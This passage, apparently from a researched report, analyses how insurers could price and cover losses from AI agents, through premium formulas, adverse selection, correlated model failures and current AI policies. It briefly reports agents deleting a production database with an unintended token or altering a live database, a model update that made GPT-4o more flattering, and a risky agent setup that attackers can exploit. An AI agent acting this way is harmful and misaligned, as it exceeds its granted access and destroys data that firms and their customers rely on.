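A minimum capital rule would let firms use agents for risky work only if they had enough assets to pay for an accident. The main objection is that it would stop some firms from delegating when they should. At an accident rate of 1 in 50,000, the firm with $100,000 produces an average gain of $400,000 a year after all losses, whoever bears them. A $500,000 requirement would prevent that gain. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. A firm with $499,000 has a break-even rate of 1 in 9,980,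 so excluding it would prevent very few bad decisions.

Compulsory insurance deals with this problem by requiring the firm to pay for the expected loss instead of holding the full amount. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, the premium would be $10 per run at a loss rate of 1 in 50,000, and the firm would delegate. At 1 in 5,000, the premium would be $100, and the firm would not delegate. The firm would rarely buy full cover voluntarily, because four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that its owners could otherwise leave to customers.

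The strongest objection to insurance is that it can make firms less careful. If the insurer can see that the firm has hired the reviewer with the 80% catch rate, the insurer can cut the yearly premium by $76,000, so the firm saves money by paying $10,000 for the checks. If the insurer can't see this, the premium stays the same and a fully insured firm has no reason to check. Without insurance, the firm would pay for the checks to protect its own $100,000. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance is better than a capital rule when insurers can observe care, but may be worse when they can't.

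Insurers can check some precautions against AI agents' mistakes much more easily than others. An insurer can verify that backups are on a separate system or that the agent has no permission to delete databases. It can't easily tell whether an engineer reads each request before approving it, although planting harmful commands to see whether the engineer rejects them would provide some evidence. Requiring insurance would also in effect prevent a firm from using agents if it couldn't find any insurer to cover AI losses.

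A vendor guarantee would make the vendor pay when its agent causes a severe loss. Vendors often have more money than their customers, and they control the model. Shavell notes that extending liability in this way reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control what happens. A vendor could cover the expected loss by raising its price from $2 to $12 per run. If the firm had previously paid for its losses in full, its average gain would stay at $40.

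But the vendor doesn't control the firm's permissions. Of the 15 firms that pooled their records, 14 had a rate of 1 in 500,000 and one had a rate of 1 in 5,000. A guarantee would cost the vendor an average of $7.60 per run. If it charged everyone that amount, each careful firm would pay $7.60 per run to cover $1 of risk, while the careless one would pay the same to cover $100. Careful firms would prefer a vendor without a guarantee, and as they left, the average cost of covering the remaining firms would rise. A narrower guarantee seems more practical. The vendor could pay for losses from its own faulty updates, or for losses by firms that use settings it has approved.

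For harm to outsiders, compulsory insurance seems the most promising of the four if insurers base premiums on controls they can verify. The case is weaker when the victims are the firm's own customers. Shavell argues that customers who understand a risk will pay less for a riskier service, so the firm already has a reason to reduce it. To judge that risk, though, customers would need to know about the agent, its permissions and the firm's ability to pay. The car rental companies that used PocketOS could at least have asked about its backups, but the drivers collecting their cars had probably never heard of it.

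## How would an insurer price the risk?

An insurer starts with the claims it expects to pay, then adds its expenses and a charge for bad years. The firm in the running example has expected losses of $100,000 a year, and its premium could be anywhere from about $150,000 to $800,000, depending mainly on how many firms share the risk and how much capital the insurer has. The premium can also rise if the insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones, or if a faulty model update could hit many customers in the same year.

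### Building the premium

Xu and colleagues use this formula:

premium = (1 + *θ*) × expected claims + *λ* × CVaR95

Here *θ* is the expense loading, which pays for staff, commissions and claims handling. The tail charge, *λ*, pays for bad years. Premiums that only match average claims will sometimes fall short, so the insurer has to hold capital, and the investors who provide it want a return.

The firm's expected claims are $100,000 a year and its yearly CVaR95 is about $687,000. With an expense loading of 20%, full cover would cost:

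| Tail charge | Yearly premium | Left from $500,000 of savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $120,000 | $380,000 |
| 0.1 | $189,000 | $311,000 |
| 0.3 | $326,000 | $174,000 |
| 1.0 | $807,000 | −$307,000 |

A tail charge of 0.1 is roughly what an insurer would need if it set aside $687,000 for this one firm and paid investors 10% a year on that money. A charge of 1.0 would mean the firm pays for an average bad year every year, which would make sense only if the insurer had no capital and hardly any other customers.

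Whether the firm should buy insurance at a premium below $500,000 depends on how easily it could absorb a severe loss. Without insurance, it gains $400,000 a year on average, so a large company that could easily absorb the loss would do better uninsured at any of these prices. But the firm with $600,000 in capital, assuming logarithmic utility, would pay up to about $215,000 a year for full cover, so it would buy at a tail charge of 0.1 but not at 0.3.

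Other models use different loadings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, multiplies the size of a loss by its probability and the amount of use. It adjusts the result for the system's design, the industry and the risk of simultaneous claims, then divides by one minus the profit margin. With a 10% margin and no adjustments, the running example's premium would be $111,000. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of firms adopting AI, uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95, which would give $295,000 when applied to the example's expected claims alone. That multiplier is a setting in the simulation, so it isn't evidence of what insurers charge. The simulated premiums also rise after a period with many claims, or when the insurer runs short of capital.

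### One run, one firm or a thousand firms

The formula gives very different answers depending on what the insurer applies it to. For a single run, the expected claim is $10 and CVaR95 is twenty times that, or $200. With a tail charge of 0.3, the premium is $12 + $60 = $72, which is more than the $50 the run saves. The same risk is much cheaper to insure in larger units:

| What the insurer prices | CVaR95 per run | Premium per run | Premium per firm per year |
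|---|---|---|---|
| One run | $200 | $72 | $720,000 |
| One firm's year | $69 | $33 | $326,000 |
| A year for 1,000 independent firms | $11 | $15 | $154,000 |

The expected claim is $10 in every row, so pooling reduces only the charge for bad years. That charge falls because 1,000 firms are very unlikely to have bad years at the same time if their losses are independent. The firm with $600,000 would buy insurance at $154,000.

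The premium would not fall below $150,000 however large the pool, because the formula applies the tail charge to all claims in a bad year, including the expected claims the insurer has already charged for. If the charge applied only to claims above the expected amount, the premium would approach $120,000 as the pool grew.

Xu and colleagues price individual runs, but their runs are much riskier than one with a 1-in-50,000 chance of a loss. For the agent that fixed a date-reading program and then changed a live database, the estimated chance of failure is 22% and the expected loss is $6,453. With a 5% expense loading, a tail charge of 0.3 and a $50 fee, the premium is $12,324, less than twice the expected loss. When the chance of a loss is 1 in 50,000, the premium for a run priced separately is more than seven times the expected loss.

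### Testing the formula on simulated customers

Xu and colleagues tested several pricing methods on 25,000 simulated runs. The runs covered four types of customer, from read-only users with about $2,000 of assets at stake to financial teams with about $250,000. Each run had a hidden chance of failure, and the methods were judged by how close their estimates came to the run's true expected loss.

Charging every user of the same agent one price gave an average pricing error of $17,700 per run. Basing the price on the customer, the task and the record of the agent's actions reduced the error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per run, while financial customers received a subsidy of up to $55,000.

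The customers, runs and losses in this test were all synthetic. The simulation generated each record of actions from the hidden chance of failure, so the records were bound to contain information about it. In a second test, the researchers used records of 1,000 real coding-agent runs and priced each type of customer using data from the other three. The error fell by 69% for financial customers and by at least 93% for the others. The agents' actions were real, but the researchers still used rules to set the customers' assets and the dollar losses. The results are decent evidence that charging everybody the same price works badly, but they are little help in working out the right price.

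The researchers also simulated whether premiums would cover claims and administrative costs over one period, without outside capital or reinsurance. With a tail charge of 1.0, premiums were sufficient in 79.8% of simulated portfolios, compared with 4.5% under a rival formula without the CVaR95 term. With a tail charge of 0.3, the figures were 23.8% and 1.7%. The rival formula was a weak benchmark, since it would have set a premium of about $3,732 for the database run, well below the expected loss. But when Xu and colleagues removed the CVaR95 term from their own formula, premiums were sufficient in only a low single-digit percentage of portfolios, even with a higher expense loading.

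Higher premiums put off buyers. At a tail charge of 0.3, 14.8% of potential customers bought cover, compared with 57.4% under the rival formula using the same information about runs. At a tail charge of 1.0, insurance was worthwhile for 51.5% of the synthetic runs when the agent acted freely, and for 67.5% when the insurer could require the best available control, such as a selective review. The researchers acknowledge that this solvency test is weaker evidence than the pricing test because it depends more on invented losses.

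Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can price an agent this way only if the agent has a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable runs. They show that the number of past runs an insurer needs grows in proportion to the number of features it must consider. An agent that only handles maintenance tickets has a limited set of tools and ways to fail. A general-purpose agent might edit code today and negotiate a contract tomorrow, so its record on one job would be of little use for predicting losses on the next. A defined role also lets a claims adjuster check whether the policy covered what the agent was doing.

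### When careful firms leave the pool

Adverse selection happens when an insurance price attracts risky customers and drives away safe ones. Suppose there are three equally large groups of firms. Each firm handles 10,000 tickets a year, and each severe loss costs $500,000. Each firm would pay up to twice its expected losses for full cover. For simplicity, the insurer adds 20% for expenses and nothing for bad years.

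| Chance of a severe loss per run | Expected claims | Price based on the firm's own risk | Most the firm would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |

An insurer that couldn't tell the firms apart would have to charge them all $160,000. The safest firms would leave, and the insurer would have to raise the price to $210,000 to cover the average cost of insuring the rest. The middle group would then leave too. Only the riskiest firms would be insured, at $300,000 each, even though every firm would have bought at a price based on its own risk.

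The insurer can't solve this quickly from claims records, because even the riskiest group has no severe loss in about 61% of years. It could instead look at permissions, backups and how many runs the firm makes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends testing each customer's system as well. Ordinary performance tests would help estimate how often the system fails, and deliberate attempts to break it would show how bad a failure could be. Insurers in other fields already charge safer customers less. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

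It's unclear how well such tests would predict claims. In *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, the insurance adviser Joerg Proeve writes that nobody has publicly shown how to turn an AI test score into an estimate of the frequency and size of losses, and then into a price. A score can change with the test, the model version and how a business uses the model. Proeve also quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re as saying that insurers who can't test a model "end up pricing uncertainty rather than risk."

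That uncertainty can push the premium above what delegation saves. If an insurer thought the firm was equally likely to have the good agent (one severe loss in 100,000 runs) or the bad one (one in 5,000), it would expect $525,000 a year in claims. With the 20% expense loading alone, the premium would be $630,000. A firm that could prove it had the good agent would pay only $60,000, so it would have a strong reason to share its logs. However, Proeve notes that customers worry an insurer might use such data against them in a dispute over a claim.

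### When insurance makes firms less careful

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the loss. A fully insured firm might skip checks or use its agent on more valuable databases. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several ways insurers can respond, including deductibles, risk-based premiums, monitoring, and refusing claims from customers who break the policy's terms.

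A deductible is the part of each loss that the insured firm pays itself. Checking the riskiest tenth of tickets costs $10,000 a year and, at an 80% catch rate, prevents an average of 0.152 severe losses a year. If the premium doesn't depend on the checks, they are worth the firm's money only when the deductible is above about $66,000. At a 30% catch rate, the deductible would have to be above $175,000.

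Deductibles also make insurance cheaper. A $100,000 deductible would lower the $326,000 premium by about $65,000, although the firm would bear only $20,000 of the expected losses itself. But a deductible works only if the firm can pay the $100,000. Xu and colleagues also suggest having the customer pay a percentage of each loss, so that the customer's share grows in proportion to the loss.

A policy limit is the most an insurer will pay. Like a cap on an agent's spending, it makes the average claim easier to estimate when losses vary enormously in size. But the firm would have to pay the part of the largest losses above the limit, which is the part it most needs insured.

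Checking the riskiest tenth, with an 80% catch rate, would prevent $76,000 in expected losses. If the insurer can see the checks, it would lower the premium by about twice that amount, from $326,000 to about $173,000, because the checks also reduce CVaR95 and therefore the tail charge. Backups would lower the premium even further, to about $13,000 for full cover, if they reduced every severe loss to $20,000.

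Questionnaires are a poor way to verify such controls. Proeve says that cyber insurers used to ask whether applicants had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and about half of those who said yes had not set it up properly. Insurers may also be reluctant to look closely, because a customer may be able to sue if the insurer finds a weakness and does nothing about it.

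*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers instead get data from model suppliers and cloud companies, such as which tools an agent uses and whether approval steps take place. Xu and colleagues propose changing the price during a run. In the database example, the estimated chance of failure rises from 4.7% at the start to 22.6% after the database change, so the price would rise nearly fivefold. A customer could try to avoid this by stopping just before the step that raises the price and restarting, so the contract would have to charge for the risk already reached.

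Evidence from cyber insurance suggests that careful underwriting helps, but doesn't show exactly how. As ransomware attacks surged in 2020, the gap between the best and worst quartiles of large US cyber insurers, measured by the share of premiums paid out in claims, widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes this partly to insurers helping customers prevent losses. The best insurers may also have chosen safer customers, which would benefit them without reducing the total number of losses.

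### One faulty update, many claims

An insurer covering 1,000 firms like the one in the running example would expect about 200 severe losses a year, or $100 million in claims. If the losses were independent, the standard deviation of total annual claims would be about $7 million.

If a faulty model update also causes one severe loss at each of 100 firms once every 50 years, expected claims rise by only $1 million a year, or 1%. In the year it happens, though, claims rise by $50 million, seven times the usual variation.

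Insuring more firms doesn't remove this risk if the update hits the same share of them. Xu and colleagues show that, as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches:

*q*(1 − *q*) × (extra average claim in a shared-failure year)²

Here *q* is the yearly chance of the shared failure, 1 in 50. The extra claim averages $50,000 across all the firms, so the standard deviation can't fall below about $7,000 per firm:

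| Firms insured | Variation per firm, independent losses only | Variation per firm, with the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $22,400 | $23,400 |
| 1,000 | $7,100 | $9,900 |
| 10,000 | $2,200 | $7,300 |
| 100,000 | $700 | $7,000 |

A premium based on CVaR95 also only partly reflects the risk from the update, because CVaR95 averages losses over the worst one in 20 years and the update comes once in 50 years. With a tail charge of 0.3, adding the update to the pool of 1,000 firms raises the premium by less than $6,000 per firm, but the insurer must pay an extra $50 million in the year it happens. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers also model losses expected only once in 100 or 250 years.

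Shared failures are plausible because many companies use the same few models. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three suppliers account for over 80% of the market. As an example of a shared failure, it cites a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o more flattering, which OpenAI withdrew about a week later. A court ruling that expanded liability for AI or an outage at a large cloud company could also increase many customers' claims at once.

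*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) contrasts a faulty model update with a hurricane, which has an external cause and does damage in proportion to its measurable strength. Insurers have a century of storms to study but no comparable record of faulty updates. The paper also cites an insurance broker's view that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but can't easily price a failure at a model supplier that affects many customers.

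An insurer can reduce the problem by spreading its customers across suppliers. If the 1,000 firms were divided equally among three unrelated models, each with a faulty update once in 50 years, one update would hit about 33 firms and cost $17 million. Expected claims would be the same, but the variation caused by updates would fall from $7 million to about $4 million. An insurer can also exclude failures that begin with a model supplier, but it would then need detailed logs to tell a faulty model from a badly configured agent, and its customers would be uninsured against faulty updates.

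### Reinsurance and public backstops

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, against years with unusually high claims. The insurer with 1,000 customers could buy cover for up to $50 million of claims above $120 million. The reinsurer would expect to pay about $600,000 a year, nearly all of it for claims caused by faulty updates. Even if it charged three times that, the cost would be only $1,800 a year per insured firm. But if it covered ten such insurers whose customers all used the same model, one faulty update would cost the reinsurer about $300 million.

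Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, and they have so far survived some large shared losses. Trout reports that the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet the cyber insurance industry paid out only 32.4% of its premiums in claims that year. A faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion without causing large premium increases. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers priced the risk fairly well, but notes that exclusions and limits also protected them. Customers are much less protected, since insurance covers between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

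Insurers can also raise capital from outside the insurance industry by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds are expensive because investors have to put up the full amount in advance, and the bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

Nuclear power offers a model for insuring larger losses. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant's owner buys $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or about $15 billion in total (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the law encouraged private investment by capping each plant's liability.

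The 1,000 firms could make a similar arrangement. If each agreed to pay up to $50,000 after a faulty update, they could cover the $50 million without paying for it in other years. They would also have a reason to check one another's controls. However, some firms might be unable to pay, especially those that had just lost their own databases.

Nuclear insurers were also good at estimating a rare risk with little data. A 1981 study of their premiums, which Trout cites, found that they assumed about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). A government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000, but later accident data supported the insurers. This is encouraging for insuring AI agents, but an agent can change with every model update, while reactors change slowly and engineers can inspect each one.

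Governments can cover losses too large for private insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that private markets could provide limited cover for AI disasters costing less than $50 billion, but almost none above that. In the running example, losses would reach $50 billion only if 100,000 firms each had a severe loss. Smaller shared failures are therefore mostly for private insurers and reinsurers to cover.

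A government backstop can keep insurance available after a disaster. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, many excluded it, and some construction projects stopped because their loans required insurance. The US government then agreed to share future losses, which brought insurers back. But a backstop can also cause moral hazard, because firms and insurers have less reason to prevent losses that taxpayers will cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says there is evidence that this happened with terrorism insurance. A government could respond by charging for the protection and requiring basic controls, such as backups that an agent can't delete.

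Some countries share nuclear risks across borders too. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention's layers of at least €700 million in private insurance, €500 million from national sources and €300 million backed jointly by several countries. It also warns that a similar scheme for AI could cause disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Insurers would have to decide, for example, whether 100 databases wiped after one update were one loss or 100, since deductibles and limits often apply to each loss. After the attacks on the Twin Towers, billions of dollars depended on whether they counted as one event or two.

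## What AI insurance can firms buy in 2026?

Firms can now buy insurance that explicitly covers AI losses, with limits of up to about $50 million. Most of it covers claims by other people, so it may not pay to restore a firm's own database. Ordinary business policies might pay for some of an agent's mistakes, but many were written without AI in mind, and a growing number now exclude it. These exclusions and limits show that insurers are wary of AI, but they don't show how likely insurers think a severe loss is.

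### From silent cover to exclusions

A policy gives silent cover when it neither names nor excludes AI losses. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) finds silent cover in professional, public liability, cyber and directors' policies. It compares this with "silent cyber" a decade ago, when insurers realised that ordinary policies might cover hacking. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites an estimate from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent. The estimate is by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells specialist AI cover and so gains if firms distrust their existing policies.

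The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026 (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI. Another excludes only the personal and advertising injury. The third excludes AI-related injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

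Some insurers have written much broader exclusions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the think tank CSIS, quotes a W. R. Berkley clause that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could lose cover merely because someone alleged that AI was involved. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and CSIS cites an April news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests.

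Insurers with permission to use an exclusion might not use it. AIG filed for one but said it had no current plans to apply it. In July, an executive who helped write the ISO exclusions told Jergler that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A month later, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described them as spreading through both general and professional liability policies. None of this shows what share of policies have a generative AI exclusion. ISO is also drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

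### What counts as "arising out of" AI?

In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over how broadly the new exclusions apply. ISO defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code. An agent built on a language model almost certainly fits this definition, but it is less clear whether other systems do. Lyons describes an AI camera system that wrongly passes a whole run of defective products. The insurer might call each "pass" a response, while the manufacturer could argue that the system only sorts products and creates nothing.

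It is also unclear how directly AI must cause the harm for an exclusion to apply. For example, an engineer might edit a repair manual drafted by AI, and a customer might get hurt following it. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so a loose causal connection may be enough. But they tend to read unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour, and the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. That could be difficult with agents, which Li notes may leave little record of what they did.

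*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares insurers' public statements with 55 kinds of AI threat. It counts only three that ISO's wording clearly excludes, but says a broad reading could exclude many more. It counts 39 that Berkley's clause excludes.

### A wiped database as a test claim

Suppose an agent deletes a firm's production database, as happened to PocketOS, and the firm loses $500,000. Of that, $300,000 is lost income and the cost of restoring data, and $200,000 is compensation that customers demand.

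The firm would probably try its cyber policy first, since these policies often pay for restoring data and for lost income, but many require an attack. *AI Cyber Insurance* (Pan, 2026) describes a hypothetical insurer that refuses a similar claim because its policy covers unauthorised access by malicious outsiders, whereas the agent had logged in properly and had permission to act. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had meant it to use, so a firm in that position could argue that the access was unauthorised, but it still couldn't show that a malicious outsider was involved.

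Some cyber policies also cover accidents, such as a system failure or a mistaken deletion by staff. A claim for an agent's mistake might depend on whether the agent counts as staff. CSIS describes advice that firms check how their policy defines "user", which was written with input from about 700 security chiefs. If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their wording.

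Professional liability insurance, often called errors and omissions cover, pays when customers claim that a firm's service failed them. The law firm Fenwick notes that the version for technology companies could cover software errors, so it might pay the $200,000. It wouldn't normally pay the firm's own $300,000. It also might not pay the $200,000 if the policy has an AI exclusion like Berkley's, or if the customers rely on a guarantee or indemnity in their contract, which the specialist insurer Armilla warns such policies may exclude.

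General liability insurance is the least likely to pay. It covers physical injury and damage to tangible property, and standard American policies don't treat electronic data as tangible. The insurer could therefore refuse this claim even without an AI exclusion. The ISO wording would matter more if an agent controlled a machine that injured someone or published something defamatory.

Even if the cyber and professional policies both paid, the firm would recover only $300,000 of its $500,000 loss if each policy had a $100,000 deductible. The insurers could also argue over which policy covers which costs. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) proposes combining existing types of insurance with dedicated AI cover and setting explicit rules for dividing a loss between them. If the agent had instead sent money to the wrong account, the firm might need another policy. According to CSIS, lost financial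 assets require separate crime insurance, which most companies don't have.

### Policies that name AI

Affirmative cover names AI losses as covered. Three of the best-known products pay in quite different situations:

| Product | When it pays | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | An AI system misses an agreed target for accuracy or errors | Set for each guarantee |
| Armilla's liability policy | Claims over AI output, agents' mistakes, leaked data or damaged property, and some regulatory investigations | $25 million in total, $5 million per model |
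| AIUC's liability policy | An agent gives false information, infringes intellectual property or leaks data | $50 million |

Since 2018, Munich Re has offered aiSure, which backs the performance guarantee an AI supplier gives its customers. The cover suits a system whose accuracy gradually declines, but it would do little for the firm in the running example. If the guarantee promised that 99% of tickets would succeed, one wiped database in 10,000 tickets would lower the success rate by only 0.01 percentage points, and the guarantee would not pay.

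Armilla launched its policy in April 2025. Lloyd's' *Armilla AI* lists the company as a coverholder, which means it can sell policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla (2026) announced the $25 million limit in January. The policy explicitly covers claims over an agent's incorrect decisions, so it seems to suit the customers' $200,000. Because it is liability insurance, it would not normally pay for the firm to restore its own data. A firm that uses one model for everything should look at the $5 million limit, which would pay for ten severe losses if they were all customers' claims.

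AIUC's insurance comes with a safety standard called AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) reports that independent auditors test agents against the standard and that safer agents are cheaper to insure. ElevenLabs, which supplies AI voices, is one of AIUC's policyholders. When a supplier has insurance, its customers are more likely to get paid if they win a claim against it, but any liability cap in the supplier's contract could still limit how much they receive.

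Testudo, which launched in January 2026, serves medium and large companies that use generative AI. Its policy covers legal claims made against the customer during the policy period. HSB, part of Munich Re, introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. In June, CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing policy types. AXA XL has offered an AI extension to its cyber policy since 2024, but CSIS says it covers only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. A firm that rents a model from Anthropic or OpenAI would not qualify.

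Insurers ask for different evidence. Munich Re needs a performance measure it can check, and has itself evaluated a mortgage-screening tool it insures. Beazley asks structured questions about how customers govern their AI. In Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, the risk-modelling company CyberCube says insurers want to know whether agents have only the permissions they need, what safeguards apply before an agent deletes data, and whether the firm would notice unusual behaviour. Specialists also stress fast recovery, so good backups and narrow permissions should make cover easier to buy.

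There is little reliable public information on what these policies cost. A survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, cited by CSIS, found that more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for policies that explicitly covered generative AI. This is evidence of demand, not of what insurers charge. Buyers may also be left unprotected if the insurer fails, because several of the specialist products are "surplus lines" policies, which US state guarantee funds usually don't cover.

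### Mapping what insurers say they cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which makes 1,430 combinations. Insurers had a visible position on only 461, of which the paper classifies 53% as covered, 28% as silent and 20% as excluded.

The paper lists false output and gradually declining accuracy among the risks that several products cover. Employees' unapproved use of AI falls mainly into the silent group. The paper also identifies three cases that ordinary private insurance doesn't handle well. The first is an agent that can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can send messages out, a combination that an attacker can exploit. The paper recommends removing one of these three abilities before looking for insurance. The second is a company that deliberately exaggerates its use of AI, because liability insurance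 has never covered intentional deception. The third is the failure of a model that many insured firms share, which is the only case the paper considers a new kind of insurance problem.

The 53% figure probably overstates how much cover exists, and the researchers call it an upper bound. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public material named it, even though conditions in the contract might defeat a claim. The percentages also give every combination equal weight, so they don't show what share of actual losses insurers would pay. In a companion study of 3,054 incidents, seven products covered declining accuracy, which had no recorded cases, but only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat.

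A table from the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, shows much less coverage than *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. The table, which CSIS reproduces, compares 14 types of AI risk with eight ordinary types of business insurance and marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded. The results differ partly because more than half of that paper's 26 items are products that name AI, while the table covers ordinary insurance. Some of the table's exclusions also have little to do with AI. Patent infringement, for example, usually needs a specialist policy whether a person or an AI commits it.

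### Guarantees for a single job

Most business insurance covers a firm for a year. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which instead attaches a guarantee to each job an agent does.

In one example, a user wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. A third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the job succeeded. The agent needs the $10 before anyone can check its work, so the user can pay an underwriter 20 cents to insure that money. The underwriter asks the agent's provider for $1 in collateral. If the agent loses the $10 in a way the policy covers, the underwriter reimburses the user, using the provider's $1 towards the cost, and the user also gets the fee back. If the user declines the insurance or the provider refuses to put up collateral, the job can go ahead only if a person explicitly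 accepts the risk.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter knew each job's true risk and charged only its expected loss, users chose cover for 45% of jobs, and their average losses fell by 61%. When the premium was doubled, users chose cover for 13% of jobs, and their average losses fell by 24%. The underwriter ended with a small deficit at the lower price, which the researchers take as evidence that it must charge more than the expected loss. A real insurer does need to charge more, but this deficit could easily be bad luck, because a premium equal to the expected loss breaks even on average.

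The simulation is more useful for showing what happens when an underwriter misjudges risk. An underwriter that recognised no risk charged nothing, attracted users for 82% of jobs, and ended with a deficit nearly 50 times as large. Its customers seemed well protected only because the simulation let it keep paying claims after its money ran out.

The researchers invented the failure rates and did not try to match real ones. Their standard works best for payments and trades, where everyone knows in advance how much money the agent could lose. It is harder to apply to a database, because the loss depends on what the agent deletes and how long recovery takes.

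Providers could also struggle to fund the collateral. In one set of tests, the settings that reduced user losses most required collateral of about 12% of the amount at stake, even for a job with almost no risk. At that rate, a provider working on a $500,000 database would have to put up about $60,000 per ticket. It would get this back after a successful run, but handling 100 such tickets at once would require about $6 million.

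### Will insurers offer much more cover?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates on incident data, standards, pricing and monitoring. Even a $1 billion limit would be 20 times the limit AIUC offers now.

CSIS instead sees insurers retreating, with specialist products too small to make up for the exclusions. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to become mainstream. It also cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on making customers secure. A large AI insurance market could therefore develop without making AI agents much safer.

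Both reports recommend better incident data and common standards, so that insurers can tell how risky a customer is. CSIS gives government a larger role, proposing a federal incident database, licensed inspectors and a public backstop for the largest shared losses.

The market for AI insurance may grow. In the survey of corporate buyers, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Jergler that broad exclusions could make policies less attractive, and that some insurers may charge for the risk instead of excluding it. But better data wouldn't stop one faulty model from causing losses at thousands of firms. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* concludes that this risk fails two basic tests of insurability, because the losses aren't independent and customers wouldn't pay a premium high enough to cover them. It predicts that insurers will cap or exclude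 losses from a model supplier's failure before anyone creates a large public scheme.

Limits in the billions by 2030 therefore seem optimistic unless governments or outside investors take on some of the shared risk. A single $500,000 loss is much easier to insure because it is far below the limits insurers already offer.

### What exclusions and limits reveal

An exclusion shows that an insurer doesn't want to cover a risk under that policy at its current price. The insurer may think the risk is high, be unable to estimate it, or prefer to sell separate cover. It may also be worried about a different risk, such as lawsuits over generative AI. CSIS cites a roughly tenfold rise in the cumulative number of such lawsuits in the US between 2021 and 2025, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. An insurer could reasonably exclude AI because of these cases without having a view on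 how often agents delete databases.

Low limits are just as ambiguous, because an insurer that offers $25 million of cover may think the largest possible loss is higher or lower than that. If 1,000 such customers all used the same model, one faulty update could leave the insurer owing up to $25 billion, so it might keep limits low even if it thought each customer was fairly safe. A new insurer may also keep limits low because it has little capital.

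A firm could, for example, ask an insurer to quote for the same cover with and without the agent's permission to delete databases. The difference in price would show how much risk the insurer thinks that permission adds.

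## Where do firms draw the line in practice?

In the best-documented cases, firms let AI agents read and draft freely but put a person, a sandbox or an automatic check between the agent and live systems. This fits the break-even rule because it limits the size of a loss whose probability is unknown. There is much less evidence that people concentrate their approvals on the most dangerous actions, and some users give agents more freedom than their experience justifies. Official surveys provide little evidence on these practices because they mostly measure whether firms use AI, not what firms let it do.

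### Counting the firms that use AI

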